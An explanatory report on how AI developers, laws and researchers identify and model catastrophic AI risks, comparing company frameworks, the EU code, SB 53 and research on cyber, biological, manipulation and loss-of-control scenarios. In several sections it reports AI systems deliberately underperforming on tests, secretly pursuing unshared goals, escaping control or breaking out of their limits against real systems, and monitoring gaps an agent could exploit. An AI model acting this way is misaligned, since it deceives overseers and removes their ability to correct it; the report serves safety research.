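| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control, including AI that improves itself; harmful manipulation | Mostly capabilities, with examples. Manipulation has no thresholds |
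| Google DeepMind, as graded in 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; tentative levels for AI with the wrong goals | Capabilities, with some reasoning about what could follow if someone stole the model |
| Meta, as graded in 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | An outcome to prevent, a scenario that leads to it and the capabilities it would take |

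Meta comes closest to describing a path to harm. It starts with the harm and reasons backward, as an analyst does with a fault tree. One of its outcomes is the fully automated takeover of a well-protected company network. An AI model breaks in, spreads, finds sensitive data and steals it or holds it for ransom, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. One capability that would make this possible, according to Meta, is solving complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. Meta gives no likelihoods, so the path is not a full risk model, but it does show why the puzzles matter. SaferAI's graders found one more detailed example in the framework of Elon Musk's company xAI, which sets out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon.

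OpenAI's thresholds cover fewer of the steps to an attack than Anthropic's. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three tiers for CBRN weapons if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This corresponds to success in the laboratory in Righetti's formula for the bioterrorism scenario. The tier does not cover whether anyone would try, whether they could release the agent undetected, or how many people would die. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also covers obtaining and deploying them, so it includes part of what Righetti calls operational success.

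OpenAI and Anthropic both compare some of their models with the tools of a fixed year. OpenAI's baseline for known biological and chemical threats is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its baseline for new weapons as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds little risk compared with the previous one but the total increase is large.

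The list in Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it deals with other concerns and legal duties elsewhere. Yet it restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. That was probably the right decision, but nobody could have predicted it from the list.

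The ease of testing also affects what a company looks for. Anthropic's threshold for automated research could apply to energy, robotics or weapons development, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". Even so, the threshold was hard to define, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. One way AI could meet it is by doubling the rate of AI progress. If developers normally triple their computing power and make their methods three times as efficient each year, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

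### Why some dangers stay off the lists

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five areas that don't yet meet these criteria, including AI that copies itself, AI that deliberately does badly on tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for these areas. It deals with persuasion outside the framework, by investigating misuse and setting rules on political campaigning.

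It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable before setting a threshold for it, since a company can't act on a limit it has no way to check. It is harder to defend requiring this before tracking a danger at all, because some of the dangers on OpenAI's waiting list are hard to measure for the same reason they are worrying. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on tests makes every other measurement less reliable.

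Other companies say loss-of-control scenarios are too uncertain to specify. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out AI that acts or copies itself independently because research on these risks often lacks "clear theoretical threat models" and proven methods. Google DeepMind describes its levels for AI with the wrong goals as exploratory and sets no limit on acceptable risk for them. OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

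These companies are right that the research is immature, and a precise threshold based on a guess could waste effort or give false confidence. But developers set biological thresholds even though the estimates for bioterrorism are also very uncertain. Two estimates of how many people would attempt an attack differed by a factor of 100. Weak evidence also can't show that a risk is small. A company could write down a loss-of-control scenario without probabilities and say what it would need to learn before setting a threshold.

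Companies also have reasons to keep some details of their risk analysis private. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and may remove passages to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or avoid helping people cause harm. The risk of helping people cause harm is a strong reason to withhold details about biology, and Righetti also withheld part of the reasoning on that subject. It is a weaker reason to withhold details of how a model might sabotage its own developer, because a terrorist has little use for them. Anthropic promises to disclose where it has removed text and to show the full report to at least 200 employees. If a report covers a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, outside experts must also review the report.

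### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act includes separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which also apply to companies outside the EU that offer their models there. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that developers can comply with these rules by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect society at large.

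A company that signs the code agrees to search for risks instead of starting from a fixed list. It considers how its model could threaten public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It examines the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides which ones are systemic. Whatever it concludes, it must treat CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. It then writes scenarios for each systemic risk and uses them to analyse how likely and how severe the harm could be.

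This is a better procedure than choosing a few areas and testing for them, but it has a large gap because the code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to use and how detailed they are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of what it does under the code, lists only the four compulsory risks. OpenAI may have searched thoroughly and found no other systemic risk, or it may not have searched at all. The public can't tell which, because only the EU's AI Office receives the full framework.

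Developers may do little analysis even of a risk they are required to assess. OpenAI writes that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring a model after release may be more useful than testing it beforehand. This approach is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but OpenAI would still need a scenario to know what to monitor.

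Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December the Commission had held this power for four months, which is very little time for a dispute about the quality of a risk search to end in a fine. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show in another way that it follows the law.

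Gardhouse and colleagues warn that leaving so much to developers could weaken the rules. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. This is a poor assumption for AI agents. For example, a developer may write scenarios for a model that answers questions, and a customer may later connect the model to a bank account.

### How two American states define a catastrophe

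California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they assess catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
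- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The bill had no separate category for a model that escapes control. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that bring the law much closer to California's.

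Companies use very different definitions of their own:

| Source | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
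| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | "Existential threats" or similar, with no number | No number |

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI instead uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, and explains that its own policy may define catastrophe differently.

California's definition includes parts of a scenario, a consequence and a way of causing it, which makes it more precise than "severe harm". But it leaves out most of the cyberattacks that SaferAI modelled, because people direct those attacks with AI's help and the model does not act without human oversight. The definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes more attacks. Even if AI made SaferAI's small-company ransomware attacks 20 times as common and the total damage passed $2 billion a year, no single attack would come close to the damage threshold. The bioterrorism scenario fits the definition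 well.

Under SB 53, developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow their own framework. SaferAI's graders point out that it is legally unclear what counts as failing to follow a framework. The law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises to interview 20 outside experts every year clearly breaks its promise if it interviews fewer, while one that says it "may consider" outside advice can ignore that advice without violating its framework.

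### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "as appropriate". A quarter of the total depends on risk identification, which has three parts:

- **Known risks:** does the company cover the main areas and explain what it leaves out?
- **Unknown risks:** does it have a way to find new kinds of danger, such as letting experts probe a model without a fixed target?
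- **Risk modelling:** does it map paths from the model to harm, put the most likely and severe ones first, and let outsiders check them?

| Company | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
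| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

The companies scored lowest on unknown risks, where none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 mention that expert probing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process for finding them. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. No company published a probability or a severity for any of its risk models.

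These scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a company may do far more than it writes down, or less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, despite a commitment to share such results. SaferAI also takes its standards from industries such as nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. And it builds risk models itself, so it is grading companies on a practice it promotes. These limitations don't explain the result on unknown risks, because a company could describe a yearly search for new dangers in a paragraph without revealing anything sensitive.

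Developers that identify risks well don't necessarily protect against them well. xAI came second on risk modelling but last on safeguards, with a score of 5%. A developer's ranking also depends on what the graders examine. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta makes more explicit commitments, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. Anthropic now promises to explain in each Risk Report how it chose the threats it assesses, which would probably earn it a better score for explaining omissions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also newer than the grades. It refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks and lists whose advice the company seeks, but it doesn't describe the steps. Neither Anthropic's new policy nor OpenAI's framework would raise the score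 for unknown risks much.

### Safety cases and the search for failures

Some developers are moving from fixed rules towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument may be that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

Anthropic used to specify safeguards for each level of capability. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and says developers should instead make a "strong argument" about the risk. It had already encountered the limits of testing in February 2026, when it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but that ruling out this level of capability had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The company therefore also published a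 report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

A safety case can only address dangers its writers have thought of. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks developers to show that small groups could not cause a catastrophe by using the developers' products or by stealing a model. Anthropic said in 2025 that so few employees could steal a model that malicious employees hardly change this particular risk. Whether or not that is right, Anthropic could only address the possibility because somebody had listed it. If there is another route to catastrophe that nobody listed, every statement in the safety case can be true and its conclusion still false.

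People who set out to show that a system is safe may also look less hard for reasons why it isn't. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the key dangers.

Defenders of safety cases reasonably reply that a proper case includes a search for hazards. In industries that have long used safety cases, engineers list the hazards and then argue that they have dealt with each one. On this view, the Nimrod case failed because it was done badly. Safety cases also require the developer to show that a model is safe, even if no one has shown that it is dangerous. And they can remain in use when particular tests are replaced. Anthropic stopped committing itself to specific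 tests in 2024 because they might miss emerging risks and because its best tests changed so often.

The defence works if the search takes place and someone independent checks it. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", and it wants outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide. But a reviewer who starts with the finished argument will tend to check the steps it contains. Reviewers would probably find more if they wrote down how they think the system could fail before reading the argument.

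## Dangers that lack an equally detailed scenario

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are only two of the risks of advanced AI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on advice from more than 100 experts and sorted the risks into three categories. Malicious use includes fraud and other crimes, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of human control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

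The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the new edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Concentration of power comes up in a foreword but has no heading of its own in the chapter on risks.

Researchers have written about all of these dangers, but they have rarely traced one from its source to a measurable consequence.

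### Loss of control

An early attempt to set out a path to loss of control came from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. In their scenario, people build an AI that can improve itself, and it creates a series of ever more intelligent successors. The result is a superintelligence, which gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum drew this as a fault tree with six conditions joined by AND:

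- It is possible for AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds the first self-improving AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, so the tree is a good guide to possible safeguards. It is less useful for judging how likely the catastrophe is, because Barrett and Baum considered the inputs too uncertain to assign probabilities. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given that the previous ones did, the probability of catastrophe would be 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. Barrett and Baum also chose not to define a "major global catastrophe", so the path ends without a measurable consequence.

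Newer scenarios are closer to present practice. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) starts with a developer that uses AI to do AI research. The system is highly capable, secretly pursues goals that the developer doesn't share, and may pass those goals on to its successors. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, mapped the ways such a system could escape control without any human carrying out the steps. It still plans to make the mechanisms and outcomes more concrete.

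Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar setting, in which an AI agent writes code inside a leading AI company. They assumed that the company already monitors the agent and has people review its code, then used STPA and two related methods to look for remaining weaknesses. One weakness is that if monitoring takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, the agent may have made many changes by then. Another is that the company may have no one with the authority to restrict a model's use. The public documents of AI companies describe who may expand the use of a model before an audit, but Carlucci and colleagues found no equivalent role for restricting it. They acknowledge that such a role may exist without the public knowing.

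No test of a model alone would find either weakness. But the analysis covers only losses to the company, such as stolen trade secrets and loss of human control over its own code, and excludes deaths and damage to society. Carlucci and colleagues limited it on purpose, because they thought that combining company and societal losses would make the analysis too vague to act on. Someone else would therefore have to describe how a company's loss of control over its code becomes a disaster for society.

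They also considered the method SaferAI used for cyberattacks but decided it would not work, because there is no agreed list of steps towards loss of control, no such catastrophe has ever happened, and tests of a model's propensities are too immature to supply the numbers. There are now some minor cases to learn from. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes several incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke out of their limits and acted against real systems without authorisation.

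Another obstacle is that people mean different things by "loss of control". Apollo Research said in 2025 that policymakers had no shared understanding of the term. Its researchers have since distinguished three degrees of it. In a deviation, the harm is small and people can easily stop it. In bounded loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still stop it, and in strict loss of control they can't. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control because AI disrupts something, even if no AI gains control. The flash crash of 2010 is arguably a small example, since for a few minutes neither people nor any single program controlled the market.

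The evidence for the individual properties that could contribute to loss of control is also weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It covered eight such properties, including strategic deception and the ability to replicate. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. On replication, the review found only two studies, and their results conflicted.

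None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may never change for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't run a fully realistic test. A developer that waits for realistic evidence of these properties may therefore get it only from an accident.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to get around this by measuring warning signs. It gives an AI system scores for motive, capability and evasion in 400 test cases and multiplies the three, so a system with no motive scores zero however capable it is. In validation, the correlation across different models and scenarios was a moderate 0.57. The score measures how close a system is to conditions in which people could lose control, but not how much harm would follow.

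### Autonomous military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, object that many loss-of-control scenarios show only that a catastrophe is conceivable, without explaining how an AI with the wrong goals would do large-scale damage. They propose a path that doesn't need a superintelligence, in which a state loses control of an AI agent it built to plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself.

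One analysis of the seven stages in a standard model of cyberattacks finds that AI tools could already complete all but the last almost independently. In 2025, the tools were weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. They have probably improved since then, because Anthropic has reported attacks in which AI agents did nearly all the work.

The actor's motives are clearer here than in most accounts of loss of control. States already threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water supplies to gain leverage, so they would probably design agents to attack these targets. A small state that can't afford nuclear weapons might also want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders. Dubber and Lazar expect both motives to push states into using agents before fully testing them. Unlike a rogue robot, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, a software agent needs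 neither and can copy itself.

In their detailed example, however, the agent is obedient. A state orders it to disrupt another country's election, and it attacks the electoral commission's records at the most damaging moment. The attack would be serious, but the state would still control the agent. To cause the catastrophe, the agent would also have to escape, keep attacking, and spread faster than defenders could remove it. GovAI's reports on worms and blackouts could help an analyst estimate the damage, although the worm model leaves out sabotage of machinery, which is what a military agent would probably attempt.

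### Biological tools and trained teams

Some AI models are built for biology, for example to design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. These tools could matter more than chatbots for the attackers that Righetti's bioterrorism model leaves out, such as states and larger groups. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* tracks them because someone could misuse them to engineer a pathogen that evades immunity or causes a pandemic.

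Most of these tools take training to use well, so a capable team is most likely to misuse them. In Righetti's model, a better design makes a release more likely to cause an epidemic and, above all, makes the epidemic deadlier. A tool could therefore add a great deal of risk even if it didn't help novices.

In December 2026, Lee and five colleagues at RAND proposed an "if-then" framework in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The framework links specific capabilities of biological tools to risk thresholds, and the thresholds to policy responses, so that governments can prepare before a tool reaches one. They write that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to particular advances in this way. A RAND report's lead author told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

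Such thresholds are especially useful because governments don't first have to agree on how many people would attempt an attack, the hardest factor in Righetti's model to estimate. Participants in a workshop for RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported the approach and wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. But choosing an indicator requires a scenario of some kind. A tool that predicts mutations also helps people who make vaccines, so restricting it would hinder their work. To decide whether the restriction is justified, a government has to consider who might misuse the tool and what else they would need.

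### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Companies and laws often group these weapons with biological ones as CBRN weapons, but a risk model for one type can't be reused for another without changes. Righetti's model depends on an epidemic, whereas a chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person. The harm from a chemical attack depends on how much of the agent the attackers can make and how many people they can expose.

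Two parts of a scenario for radiological attacks already exist. American insurers made estimates for the imaginary Atlanta bomb, and in Amazon's trial, AI improved people's attack plans. The insurers started with the explosion and the trial ended with a written plan, so neither shows whether the attackers could get the material and build the bomb.

AI could add to nuclear risk in at least two ways. It could help somebody build a weapon, or it could become part of the system that decides whether to launch one. Dubber and Lazar consider the second danger well understood, because states have discussed automatic retaliation since the 1980s and nuclear powers have said publicly that they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but an AI system could also contribute to a launch by giving false information to the person who decides.

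*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what still prevents people from modelling these risks well. It points out that CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' behaviour that SaferAI used. Chemical weapons may be the easiest place to start. The database of terrorist attempts that Righetti used would give an analyst some record of who tries and how often they succeed.

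### Harmful manipulation

Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective in experiments as content written by people. Like the click rates in the phishing trial, this is evidence about one step in a longer process. An influence campaign also has to reach people, hold their attention, and change what they do as well as what they think, and its opponents may be running their own campaign.

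Even with good data on every link, the harm would be hard to express as an average, because the same campaign could change the result of one election and not another. Suppose a candidate leads by 20,000 votes and a campaign reaches 500,000 of the voters. If it persuades 1% of them to switch from the leader to the runner-up, the lead shrinks to 10,000 and the leader still wins. If it persuades 3%, the runner-up wins.

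There is also no agreed way to measure how much damage the wrong winner does. An analyst could avoid this problem by choosing a narrower consequence, such as deaths after a false rumour about a medicine, or money lost in a bank run. This would leave out much of what people fear about manipulation, but others could at least check the path.

### Concentrated power and lost jobs

Descriptions of concentrated power usually explain a mechanism. One mechanism, which Dubber and Lazar attribute to Kulveit and colleagues, is gradual disempowerment. As AI outperforms people in more roles, the economy, culture and government depend less on people, who lose influence without any sudden takeover. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote, but these checks weaken if a company or government no longer needs people's labour or consent.

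The argument gives a reason why power might shift, but to assess how likely that is, an analyst would need many more details, such as who gains the power, in which country, over what period, and at what point people could no longer reverse the shift. A general who uses AI to replace disloyal soldiers and a company that buys up its competitors would need separate scenarios, because different controls could stop them. A coup might fail if enough officers refuse orders, while a competition authority could block the purchases.

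Job loss has the opposite problem, because it is easy to express in money but may involve no single event to analyse. If AI put one million people out of work and each lost $50,000 a year for two years, they would lose $100 billion, which matches the losses in the worst cyber scenarios. However, part of that sum could reappear as lower prices or higher profits, while a worm that wipes computers only destroys value. An analyst would have to decide whether to count the workers' losses or the net loss to society. Jackson and colleagues left job displacement out of their study, though they think it would raise some of the same methodological questions.

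Bengio and colleagues devote a section to effects on the labour market. But frameworks for catastrophic risk tend to be built around incidents, which leaves out harms such as a million separate dismissals.

### Why cyberattacks and biology came first

Cyberattacks and bioterrorism are easy to model because each involves an attacker with a goal. An analyst can list the steps the attacker would have to take, in order, and identify where the attempt could fail. A gradual loss of influence or a rise in unemployment can happen without anyone intending it, so there may be no such sequence to follow.

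Cybersecurity also has advantages such as many past cases, known types of criminals, and financial losses that victims can report. Tests for both cyberattacks and bioterrorism can resemble parts of a real attack. A model that exploits a flaw in a test network is doing something a real attacker would do, and a novice who produces a harmless virus is practising much of what a bioterrorist would need. It is hard to imagine a similar test for whether AI will concentrate power.

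A lack of past cases can't be the only reason that other dangers have less detailed scenarios, because the biological scenario lacks them too. No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, and Righetti had no standard catalogue of steps to work from. Righetti still wrote a complete path by guessing some of the numbers and identifying which ones were guesses.

One possible reason is urgency. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and an engineered epidemic could kill millions, so it makes sense to study these dangers first. Uuk and colleagues want more research on loss of control, but they advise regulators not to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

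Ease of measurement has probably influenced the order too. Touzet and colleagues found that what researchers quantify depends more on what they can measure than on which risks matter most. A danger with many interacting causes then gets fewer tests and less evidence, so it looks less serious. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control can look less well supported than simpler risks even when the danger is comparable. They suggest that regulators not demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk.

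Developers may also prefer to focus on dangers they can reduce. They can train a model to refuse requests from hackers, but that does not change who owns the most powerful models. A company that wrote a scenario about concentrated power might also have to include itself as a possible actor.

### What 272 experts expected

One way to test the argument from urgency is to ask specialists to rate many dangers on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

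The study covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally severe damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures.

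The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | No further measures | 95% interval | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
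| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks differ from concentration of power by only three percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty, and the groups of experts who rated the two risks only partly overlapped. Experts still put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% with practical measures in place. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included concentration of power.

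The probabilities are hard to believe. Respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no further measures are taken. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues advise against combining the figures this way, because the risks are probably correlated and the survey didn't ask for a joint estimate. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

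The categories are broad as well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a lone criminal to a state's autonomous weapons. Righetti's reviewers put the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker with AI help at about 0.6% a year, or 3% over five years. Even if that estimate is right, most of the 21% would have to come from other attacks. "Concentration of power" also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so one expert may have imagined a dictatorship and another a growing gap between rich and poor. The experts gave probabilities for outcomes without agreeing on how those outcomes would happen.

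The ranking is more useful than the percentages, because a general tendency to exaggerate would raise all the figures. It supports paying close attention to weapons and cyberattacks, but not putting off work on other scenarios, since the experts placed concentration of power almost as high. Analysts could study that danger as Righetti studied bioterrorism, by choosing one actor, one country and one way of taking power, and stating which numbers are guesses.

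## Which sources, events and consequences remain undescribed

The table compares the four most detailed scenarios as risk register entries, like the one for the phishing email, but with each scenario in a column instead of a row. It splits the source into capability, deployment and propensity, and gives the baseline its own field. A field is "described" if the researchers worked it out, even if they had to guess some numbers, "assumed" if they fixed it in advance, and "blank" if they left it out. The grid column follows GovAI's summary, so the full report may fill some of its blanks.

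| Field | Ransomware, small company | Worm | Power grid | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Described: scores on two hacking tests | Described: developing an elite exploit | Described: coordinating many attacks, but with no test | Described: three thresholds with tests |
| Deployment and affordances | Assumed: attackers have full use of the model | Assumed: anyone can download the model | Blank | Assumed: no further safeguards |
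| Propensities | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Actor | Described: ten groups, 200 attempts each | Described: five classes and their willingness | Described: mainly leading states | Described: numbers, persistence and willingness |
| Events | Described: nine steps | Described: the exploit, then everything else as one step | Described: two routes, without probabilities | Described: six factors, with some biology withheld |
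| Controls | Assumed: safeguards fail and defenders don't adapt | Assumed: no safeguards, though a survey compared two policies | Blank | Assumed: existing screening and policing only |
| Consequences | Described in dollars; blank for health | Described in dollars; blank for health and politics | Described in dollars; blank for deaths | Described in deaths; blank for illness |
| Baseline | Assumed: no useful AI | Assumed: no further progress in AI | Blank | Assumed: no further help from AI |

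Each of the four scenarios describes a capability, a path to harm and one kind of damage, but not how a model's own tendencies would affect the attack. The worm study includes a survey on what safeguards might achieve, and Righetti writes that safeguards could significantly reduce the risk from lone attackers, but the main estimates in both studies don't account for safeguards.

Some of these gaps are sensible, because researchers who want to know what a test score implies have to hold other factors fixed. But if a developer copies one of these scenarios into its own risk register, the register will have the same gaps.

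Ziosi and colleagues classify such problems by what prevents a solution. They attribute the neglect of affordances mainly to poor implementation, because companies could apply existing methods. They find a lack of scientific consensus on controls. Unprecedented events and delayed harms are harder to address because the established methods themselves are less suited to them.

### Tools, tendencies and people

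According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on propensities such as deliberately failing tests, and pay less systematic attention to affordances and the setting in which people use a model. Yet the same model can pose very different risks at two banks. If one bank uses it to draft letters and the other lets it approve transfers, only the second can lose money before an employee notices a mistake.

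Affordances also affect test scores. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 92% chance of success.

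It is often unclear who should look for these risks. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may build it into a product. There is no standard way to list the parts of such a system or to assign responsibility for how they interact. Some researchers have proposed an AI "bill of materials", similar to a manufacturer's list of components.

Propensities are blank in all four columns partly because the scenarios concern deliberate misuse, in which people choose the goal. But a model's tendencies still matter to an attacker, who loses time when the model invents passwords and saves time when it carries on without asking for instructions.

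Evidence about how AI systems tend to behave in everyday use is incomplete. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public posts on the social network X about AI systems that seemed to be scheming. Many users would not recognise such behaviour or bother to report it, and professional developers often can't share transcripts. The true rate is therefore almost certainly higher than the posts indicate, but only AI companies have the monitoring data that could show by how much.

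The actor field looks better because all four scenarios specify who would attack, but tests of models often leave this out. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that testers specify six things about the attacker beforehand, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A difference in time alone can make two results hard to compare. Reflection AI gave its novices five hours to write a plan, while the novices in the Boston laboratory trial had eight weeks.

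Even a complete profile of the attacker does not describe the other people whose behavior affects the risk. For example, a clerk may check an AI agent's payments carefully in the first week and stop after a month without errors. Testing the model would not reveal that change, although it could remove the last check that would stop a false invoice from being paid.

### What incident databases record

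Incident databases record what has already gone wrong with AI. Two of the main ones are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit news reports, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also relies on news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of incidents in such databases in the thousands, and researchers can now study large samples. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents that involve children.

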